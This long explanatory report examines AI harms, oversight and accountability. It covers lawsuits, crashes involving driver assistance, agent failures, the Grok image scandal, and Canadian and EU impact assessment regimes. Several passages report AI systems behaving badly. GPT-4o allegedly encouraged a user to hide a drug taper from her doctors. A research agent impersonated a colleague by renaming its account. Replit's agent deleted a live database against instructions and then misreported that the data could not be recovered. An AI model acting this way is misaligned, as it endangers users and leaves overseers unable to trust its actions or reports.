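Another suit concerns a user who did notice warning signs. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for coming off it and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) says that *The New York Times* reviewed her conversations and found she had expressed concern at least 158 times. No court had ruled on the claims when the article was published.

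If the parents' account is right, she could have stopped following the schedule on any day, but she didn't know enough about the drug to realise she should, and the chatbot's replies sometimes reassured her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after she died.

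### Cars that need a watching driver

Unlike a chatbot user, a driver can often see the danger that the software has missed. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to keep watching and take over when necessary. Bainbridge thought people do this kind of job badly because the system usually needs no help.

Even people paid to supervise an automated system can fail to do so. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 43 miles an hour, the car would cover about 108 metres in that time.

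The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it did not brake for another second, a delay Uber had added to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

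The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard, and it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the driver.

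Ordinary drivers have no employer to supervise them. In April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

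Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the US$129 million in compensation was about US$43 million, and the jury added US$200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

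The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found in 2024 that inattention was a wider problem among users of Tesla's Autopilot. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. The regulator also described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers, and the regulator then opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

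Tesla's crash figures are weak evidence that driver assistance makes driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with a US average of about one for every 700,000 miles. But people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Tesla's cars are newer than the average American car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that systems of this kind prevent crashes, though its research covered Nissan and BMW cars rather than Teslas.

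### Cars without a driver

Passengers in a driverless taxi aren't expected to watch the road. With Waymo, the largest US operator, they can ask the car to pull over or call the company's staff, who can also advise a car when its software is uncertain what to do. Waymo both develops and deploys the cars, so it can see problems across its fleet and correct the software.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company later reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over an extended total of 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

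Differences this large probably reflect a real advantage on the roads where Waymo operates, but the comparison has limits. Waymo chooses the cities and can suspend service in bad weather. Its cars drove mostly on city streets in this period, so the results provide little evidence about motorways. The human figures also need an adjustment for unreported crashes, and its size affects the result.

The mileage is also too small to establish much about deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the US traffic death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the US rate, using the same rule of three as for the benefits office.

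Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. A passenger who noticed the bus could not have braked the car. Waymo recalled its software that December.

Remote staff can also be overloaded. When a power cut in December 2025 disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, many of Waymo's cars requested confirmation from staff before crossing intersections. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo had moved supervision from passengers to its staff, but it had too few staff for an event that affected the whole fleet.

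### From a goal to an action

An AI agent turns a request into a plan and then carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference that can arise between the request and the result. The agent can misinterpret the goal, make a poor plan for the right goal, or carry out a good plan badly.

Suppose a father asks an agent to book a seaside hotel for the first weekend of the school holidays. The agent looks up the holiday dates but finds those for the neighbouring county, where the holidays start a week earlier. It compares hotels and asks him to approve paying €640 for a non-refundable room. The hotel, price and number of nights look right, and the date is plausible, so he approves. He can press a stop button at any time, but he has no reason to until he checks the school calendar, after the payment has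 gone through.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run and typically stayed hidden for another 67% of it.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A user could in principle have found that evidence, but only by reading the intermediate steps, and people delegate to agents to avoid that work.

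Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to get a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's name. That step would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

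A language model did the annotation, although the researchers compared its findings with human labels where these existed. They studied only failed runs, so the percentages are not failure rates for agents in general. The study did not include users, so it can't measure how many errors a careful person would have caught.

### How people review what agents do

Evidence about real users comes mostly from the companies that make agents. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. A good test would plant some harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many users refuse them.

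Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

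This change could be sensible, because people who no longer have to approve every small edit may have more attention left for the ones that matter. It could also be complacency. The study did not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments or what they missed. Programmers can usually run their code to see whether it works, and many keep earlier versions of it. The findings may not apply to someone whose agent sends an angry email to their landlord, because the email can't be unsent.

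Telling an agent not to do something may not stop it either. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's programming agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. By his account, it deleted the live database and then produced a message incorrectly saying that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones, which protects users even when they aren't watching the agent.

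Passi and Singh argue that agents should deliberately pause at certain points, where the user has to inspect or redirect the work before it continues. They acknowledge that an agent that stops at every step saves little time. This approach would work best if developers reserved the pauses for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. In the hotel example, a useful approval screen would show the holiday dates the agent had assumed and where it had found them.

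### When the user wants the harm

Users can't be relied on to prevent harm they are trying to cause. In late December 2025, the social network X let people use Grok, the AI system of its sister company xAI, to edit any picture posted there. Many used it to remove clothing from photographs of women, and some from photographs of children. The women had not asked for the edits and often learned of them only after the pictures were public.

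The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualised images included pictures of people in swimwear. The group could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs, so its estimate does not show how many people were victims.

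Outsiders had warned xAI about this kind of harm months before it appeared, though they did not predict the exact feature. In August 2025, after the company released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode, a coalition of consumer and child-safety groups asked US authorities to investigate. According to Reuters, the groups wrote that xAI was one small step from releasing a flood of non-consensual sexual images.

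X first restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Five days later, it announced that it would block all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. Since xAI could impose such limits within weeks of the scandal, it could probably have done so before the launch. Given the warnings, the company seems to have failed to act on a foreseeable harm, although a full judgement would require its internal records.

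### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones: Cautionary Tales in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). The name comes from the part of a car that protects the person inside, but in Elish's version a person protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape, but the control panel showed only that the system had signaled it to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them. She argues that responsibility tends to fall on people in this way because it is customary, in law and in public opinion, to look for a person in control, even when automation has left that person very little control.

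The Tempe crash partly fits her idea. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she was not merely a scapegoat, since the NTSB found that she had been distracted. If the outcome was unfair, it was because so little of the legal blame reached the company, which had given one person a tedious job and hardly checked how she did it. By contrast, the jury in the Benavides case divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla.

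Courts can also refuse to let a company blame the user. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept claims after travel, as another page of its website explained.

Air Canada told a British Columbia tribunal that Moffatt should have checked that page, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't. The chatbot may have used fixed rules, since the tribunal received no information about how it worked. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims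 decision, and Moffatt's case was easy to prove because he had kept a screenshot.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still debating whether software is one. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The company can also be liable for a defect that a later update under its control introduces. Member states must apply the directive to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

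The directive also addresses part of the knowledge gap. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's, or humiliation that doesn't amount to a medical condition, so it would exclude some of the women in Grok's pictures. Courts can also reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so companies will still have reason to argue that the user should have been watching.

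## What can an impact assessment find before a system is used?

An impact assessment is a structured way to work out, before a system is used, whom it could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation that wants the system usually carries out the assessment itself, so the assessment's reliability depends heavily on how honestly the organisation answers and who checks the answers.

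### The steps in order

Governments publish different forms, but a thorough assessment of the benefits office's model would go roughly as follows.

The office starts by writing down what the model is for and what would happen without it. The purpose should be specific enough to test, such as "find overpaid claims with 2,500 checks a year" rather than "reduce fraud", so that the office can compare the model with other ways of using the same checks. If staff picked 2,500 claims at random, they would find about 50 overpayments and trouble about 2,450 people who owe nothing. If the vendor's figures are right, the model would find 700 overpayments and trouble 1,800 people who owe nothing. The office should also consider sending claimants a text message reminding them to report a new job, which might prevent some overpayments without accusing anyone.

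Staff then describe how the model fits into the work by following one claim from the flag to the caseworker's screen, the letter and the payment system. They might discover that the payment software suspends a claim whenever a letter goes unanswered for 14 days. That rule is older than the model, but it means that someone flagged by mistake could have their claim suspended if they don't reply in time.

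The list of affected people includes claimants, their children, the employers who have to find old payslips, and the caseworkers. Some claimants are more exposed than others, such as those who have several employers, have just moved, or have a guardian who opens their post.

For each group, staff trace how an event could lead to a loss. For example, the system wrongly flags someone, the office sends a letter to an old address, nobody replies, the payment stops and the rent is late. The office can check some of these steps before launch, for instance by counting how many of last year's letters came back undelivered.

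The office next estimates the likelihood and severity of harm. If between 5% and 20% of letters go unanswered for 14 days, the 1,800 wrong flags would stop payments to between 90 and 360 people a year. Someone with savings may have a bad week after a stopped payment, but another person could lose their home, so an average loss per person would hide the most serious cases. An office that chooses its criteria for acceptable risk after seeing an estimate of 360 may decide that 360 is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues place this choice in the planning stage, before anyone looks for hazards.

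Staff should try to choose safeguards that block the path to harm rather than add another person to watch it. Turning off the automatic suspension would protect everyone who could be harmed this way, including people whose mistaken flags a tired caseworker would approve.

Finally, the office names a person with the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a committee, and decides what result would make them do so. It also has to keep some staff who can still select claims by hand. The office then sets a date for review, which might be three months after launch, or earlier if the vendor updates the model.

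This kind of assessment takes a few weeks of staff time. It can reveal the suspension rule, but it can't measure a harm too rare to appear in a trial.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has turned much of this work into a scored questionnaire. Federal departments must complete it before they start using an automated decision system, whether the system applies fixed rules or machine learning. The current version has 65 questions about risk, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026.

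| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project, including the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation and are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for safeguards such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) deducts 15% from its raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

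The questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) follow most of the steps above. Departments must state whether they considered a process without automation, how long any harm could last, whether they could reverse it, and what would happen to someone the system wrongly included or overlooked. They must also state whether they consulted the clients who could be most affected.

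A department fills in the form at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the second version and updates it on a schedule or when the system changes.

The level determines the duties. The table follows the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
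|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides |
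| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The government has since revised the directive, but expert review still begins at Level II, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The directive requires testing, monitoring, legal advice and a way to challenge decisions at every level.

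#### Scoring the benefits office

Completed forms show how many points each answer earned. One of them, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning model that sorts employment insurance claims and is much like the invented office's system. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 of these tasks arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the files in which nothing would change.

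Suppose the benefits office gives the same answers on the same version of the form. That version appears to match an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in which the maximum score was 126 points.

| Area | Office's points | Maximum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project | 2 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 7 |
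| Impact | 9 | 42 |
| Data | 18 | 44 |
| Total | 30 | 126 |

The office scores 24%, which is Level I. It doesn't have to obtain an expert review, tell claimants about the model or train its staff.

Suppose the office changes one answer and accepts that the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which was worth three points on a slightly older form. With 33 points, the office reaches 26%, which is Level II, and owes claimants a notice, an explanation of each refusal and a published expert review. But if it also earned 37 of the 46 mitigation points then available, a 15% deduction would lower its score to 28 points, or 22%, and the office would no longer have those duties.

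In a real example, the same official completed both forms for Employment and Social Development Canada, each for a model that sorts recalculations of older claims. On the older form, the official answered "yes" to the question about scrutiny, and the model was rated Level II with 27 points. On the newer form, the official answered "no", and the model was rated Level I despite scoring 30 points. The projects may have differed, but neither form explains the change.

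#### What the score can miss

Most of the office's 30 points come from data. Of its nine points for impact, seven are the minimum any system would get, because even "little to no impact" earns a point. Under the current version, a system that scored the maximum for impact and zero elsewhere would get 52 out of 169 points, or 31%. No real system would score like that, but the example shows the weakness of adding points together, since very severe harm alone leads only to Level II, where software may decide without a person.

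A department can also get a lower score because it doesn't know an answer, since the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments to pick the lowest-scoring option in that case. For a question about risk, that is the safest-looking answer, so a department that has never studied a danger may score lower than one that has. A few questions now offer "unsure" as a choice.

Someone also needs to check the arithmetic behind the answers. The official who completed the older employment insurance form reported that about 10% of recalculations change the benefit, and that the model identified claims with no change "with an accuracy of 90%". Out of 1,000 recalculated claims, then, about 900 would need no change. If the 90% means that nine in ten of the claims the model marked "no change" really had none, the model did no better than a rule that closes every claim without review. If it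 means that the model recognised 810 of the 900 unchanged claims, the model may be useful, but we would still need to know how many of the other 100 it wrongly closed. The newer form repeats the 90% figure but leaves out the 10% figure needed to interpret it.

On the newer form, the official also said that the algorithm was not difficult to explain and, later, that the system could not give reasons for its recommendations. The department did promise one good safeguard. Staff would check a random sample of the claims the model had marked as unchanged.

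The 2025 questionnaire might not have caught the fault in the American health-cost algorithm. It requires departments to say whether any input could be a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as race, but the faulty proxy in that algorithm was the target it predicted, not an input. The algorithm would also have passed the form's comparison of accuracy by race. The questionnaire has a better chance of exposing a problem like the one in Australian home care, since it includes a question about logging overrides. However, it leaves out a more direct question from the older form, about whether staff could override the system at all.

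### The two European assessments

In the European Union, a public body that uses AI to make decisions about people will often need two impact assessments: one that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required since 2018, and another that the AI Act adds.

| | Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
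| Who must do it | Any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance |
| When | Before the processing starts, with a review when the risk changes | Before the first use of a listed high-risk system, with updates when the facts change |
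| What it covers | The purpose, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks and the safeguards | How and how often the deployer will use the system, who could suffer what harm, human oversight, and the response if harm occurs |
| Who sees it | The organisation keeps it, and must consult the regulator if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority receives the results, and public bodies put a summary in an EU database, with exceptions for police and migration |

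The GDPR assessment is better for deciding whether to use a system at all, because the organisation has to justify the processing as necessary. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned. Article 27 has neither requirement, but it covers daily use in more detail and requires the deployer to say how people can complain. An office can reuse the relevant parts of its data protection assessment and, in similar cases, rely on an assessment the developer has already made. This saves work, but a developer in another country won't know about the office's 14-day suspension rule.

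The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but it doesn't require ordinary private employers to assess how that software affects fundamental rights. They will usually need to do the data protection assessment, but applicants have no general right to read it.

The rights assessment under Article 27 was due to become compulsory in August 2026, but a regulation by the European Parliament and Council (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as benefits, hiring, education and policing. The benefits office could therefore launch its model in 2026 without a rights assessment, but it would still need the assessment required by the GDPR. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, start on 2 August 2028. Some requirements may not apply in full to those products where other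 EU safety law protects people at least as well, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

### Ways of listing harms

Every form has a box where staff list the harms they can think of. Researchers have tried several ways to help people think of more.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built a tool called AHA! that combines the people a system affects with the ways it could go wrong. For each combination, it produces an unfinished story, such as one about a loan applicant whom the system wrongly rejects, and a person or a language model writes what happens next. Across five imagined systems, the method yielded 4,113 descriptions of harm. Online workers and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found affected groups and harms they thought they would have missed.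 Some worried that reading so many examples would become a chore and take the place of reflection.

A language model may be more useful for helping people think of possible harms themselves than for writing the list for them. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that shows developers news reports of past AI incidents alongside possible harms drafted by a model. The 42 participants in the study became better at spotting harms on their own after using it.

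Affected people raise different objections. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops on models that predict which children are at risk. The 35 participants, who worked in the American child welfare system or had experienced it, feared that the models would worsen existing problems and proposed alternatives that needed little or no technology. Kuo, Shen and colleagues (2023) used comic strips to show county staff, service providers and homeless people how a system already in use allocates scarce housing. Participants with no knowledge of AI criticised the system's objective, its data and the way the county used it.

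The lists drafted by language models covered a wide range of harms, while workshop participants questioned a system's purpose and contributed facts about daily life that no model had. This contrast is an impression from separate studies, because none of the four compared workshops and language models on the same system. The studies also didn't follow any system into use to find out which of the predicted harms occurred. A list of 4,113 harms could include every real one or miss the worst, and this is still true of lists from current language models, even though they write far better than those of 2023.

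Amsterdam came closer to a proper check with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the city tested the first version on past cases and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Developers adjusted the weight of the training examples, and the gap shrank.

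The city also consulted its Participation Council, which includes people on benefits. The council opposed the project, partly because it objected to treating applicants as suspects. Reweighting the data could not resolve that objection.

In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it. Its tests on old data had revealed one bias, but only the live pilot showed that the correction failed in practice and that the model brought no benefit. The council had questioned the whole idea before the pilot began.

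### Do organisations comply, and does it help?

New York City has the best-studied law of this type, although the audit it requires is much narrower than a full impact assessment. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

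In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Investigators found audits for only about 5% of the employers, but the share that obeyed the law may be higher, since many of the 391 may not use such a tool. City rules also limit the law to tools whose output counts for more than any other factor or overrides human conclusions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. When an audit is missing, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never came under it, which is the problem the title refers to.

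The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, unsurprisingly few since applicants seldom know how an employer ranked them. When auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

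Neither review measured whether the law changed who gets hired. The effect could be close to zero, or it could be larger than it appears from the number of audits, because that count excludes employers that abandoned a biased tool rather than publish its ratio.

Dutch evidence suggests that voluntary assessment leaves large gaps. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024, 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half. Some of the systems were experiments or minor office tools. Dutch public bodies can use a human rights assessment called IAMA, which Utrecht University developed for the government. A 2024 review of 15 completed IAMA assessments collected lessons from participants, but it didn't compare the systems with similar ones that hadn't been assessed, so it can't show whether the assessments prevented harm.

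Canada's system is compulsory, but few assessments have been published. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried. The federal website held 18 assessments at the time. These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because many of the tools weren't used in decisions about individuals and so fell outside the directive.

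Departments that do comply have struggled to know what standard they must meet. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told members of parliament that departments wanted a standard but nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca. There is little evidence on other methods either. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, observe that most methods for evaluating AI systems have never been tested for usability and effectiveness.

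### Who decides what counts as an impact?

The best-known criticism concerns the word "impact". Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that people construct impacts by choosing what to count, rather than finding them ready to be measured. The result can differ greatly from the harm somebody experiences, so an assessment can be formally complete and still leave out what matters to the person affected.

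On the older Canadian form, the official had to explain why the model would have little effect on people's rights, and answered that "the only impact would be a variation in benefit owing or owed". If the model wrongly closed the file of a claimant who was owed more money, the estimated loss was $300 at the median and $900 on average, which the official considered too small to significantly affect health or well-being. Someone who had recently lost a job might disagree, but the department consulted nobody outside government. On the newer form, the official justified several of the low ratings with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, which is a benefit to the department and doesn't address harm to claimants.

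Selbst (2021) argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the people who know a system best work for the organisation that wants to use it, so a regulator depends on their cooperation. Companies are used to avoiding liability and protecting revenue, and tend to interpret vague duties in ways that suit them. Under the Canadian scoring, organisations also have an incentive to score low, because a lower score means less work. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores can create new risks when readers misinterpret them. For example, "Level I" might reassure a minister who doesn't know that a single different answer would have made it Level II.

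Selbst still sees value in government-required assessments. He thinks even half-hearted ones can leave a record of how companies make these decisions, which regulators and the public can learn from and use to write better rules later. Defenders of assessments offer three remedies, of differing strength, for the problem of self-assessment.

Publishing assessments takes the least effort. Without publication, nobody outside the Canadian department could have compared the two employment insurance forms or questioned the 90% figure. But outsiders can criticise only what the department chose to write, and they need to see it in time. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended making departments publish their assessments before a system goes into use, and the directive now requires this. Publication also works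 poorly when nobody knows who should have published, as in New York.

Outside reviewers can catch errors that don't show in a published form, provided that they see the data. When Canada's immigration department built a model to speed up some work permit applications, data scientists from the foreign ministry checked both the model and the assessment, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. The reviewers worked for the same government but not for the department that wanted the model. Under the Canadian rule, a department's own answers determine whether it needs a reviewer. Basing the requirement on the type of decision instead, such as any decision to stop a benefit, would take that choice away from the department.

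Kim and colleagues propose a fuller version, in which outsiders interview everyone from managers to affected communities and inspect the data and test results. They tried it on a housing allocation tool in a public agency and a document-tagging tool in a private company, and concluded that the method could identify problems specific to each system. But they ran both trials themselves. Six outside experts gave their opinions in interviews, but this is not an independent test.

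A court can also act as the outside reviewer, though usually after the system is in use. South Wales Police completed a data protection assessment before it scanned crowds with live facial recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the assessment deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe people's right to privacy. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

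The power to refuse matters most, because a system can still go ahead after publication and review have revealed a problem. Under the GDPR, a regulator can ban processing that would break the law. When an organisation consults it in advance, the regulator normally has eight weeks to respond and can take six more. But an organisation must consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk will remain despite its safeguards, and few organisations have a reason to conclude that. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, a deployer must notify the authority but does not have to wait for its approval. In Canada, the top official in the department that wants to use a Level III system approves it, so only Level IV systems need approval from outside the department.

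Amsterdam rejected its own system without an order from a regulator. It had test results from real applications, and it was willing to lose the money already spent. The benefits office could make a similar decision easier by agreeing before its pilot starts which results would end the contract.

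## What can monitoring find once a system is in use?

If the pilot goes well and the benefits office keeps the model, the office can start replacing its estimates with counts. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring what a system does in use and what happens as a result. The office has to choose what to measure, how often, and which results should make it act. Poor choices can leave a fault in place for years, even if someone checks a dashboard every morning.

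### What the office can measure

| Measure | Example in the benefits office | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of claims with no employer number | A changed form or a broken data feed | A change in what the same data mean |
| Outputs | Flags per week | A sudden jump or fall | Whether the flags are right |
| Overrides | Share of flags that caseworkers reject | Disagreement between staff and model | Errors that staff approve |
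| Complaints | Appeals and angry phone calls | Harms nobody thought to measure | People who don't know or don't complain |
| Outcomes | Confirmed overpayments, payments wrongly stopped | Whether the model does its job | Recent cases, and claims nobody investigated |
| Differences between groups | Wrong flags by age or nationality | Unequal treatment that an average hides | Groups that are very small or that nobody records |

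A computer can count inputs and outputs overnight, because counting doesn't require knowing the right answer for any claim. If a new online form stops asking for the employer's number, the share of blank fields jumps on the first day. But steady counts are weak evidence that the system is working well, because an update that drops 50 correct flags a month and adds 50 wrong ones leaves the monthly total unchanged.

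Override rates are harder to interpret. Since 72% of the flags are wrong, caseworkers who reject only 5% of them must be missing errors. But if the override rate falls from 50% to 30% after an update, the model may have improved or the caseworkers may have less time. The office can find out which by having a second person investigate a random sample of flags without seeing the first decision. Australia's home-care system largely lost the warning that overrides can give, because assessors could not override a funding level they disagreed with.

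Complaints can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but they come only from people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to object. In Australia, probably fewer than one home-care assessment in a hundred led to a request for review. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own for general-purpose AI in health care.

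They propose that developers track drift and the system's stability, while the organisations that adopt it check whether people are using it safely. Most of these researchers work at Google, so this is partly a developer's view of how to divide the work. They acknowledge that separate data stores may hinder this monitoring. For example, the benefits office's vendor may hold the model's scores while the office holds the results of appeals. Someone has to combine the two to learn which scores led to wrongly stopped payments.

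### Drift and late results

Drift can begin in the data. For example, a large local employer might switch from monthly to weekly pay, giving the model income patterns that were rare in its training examples. The office can detect this by comparing this month's claims with older ones.

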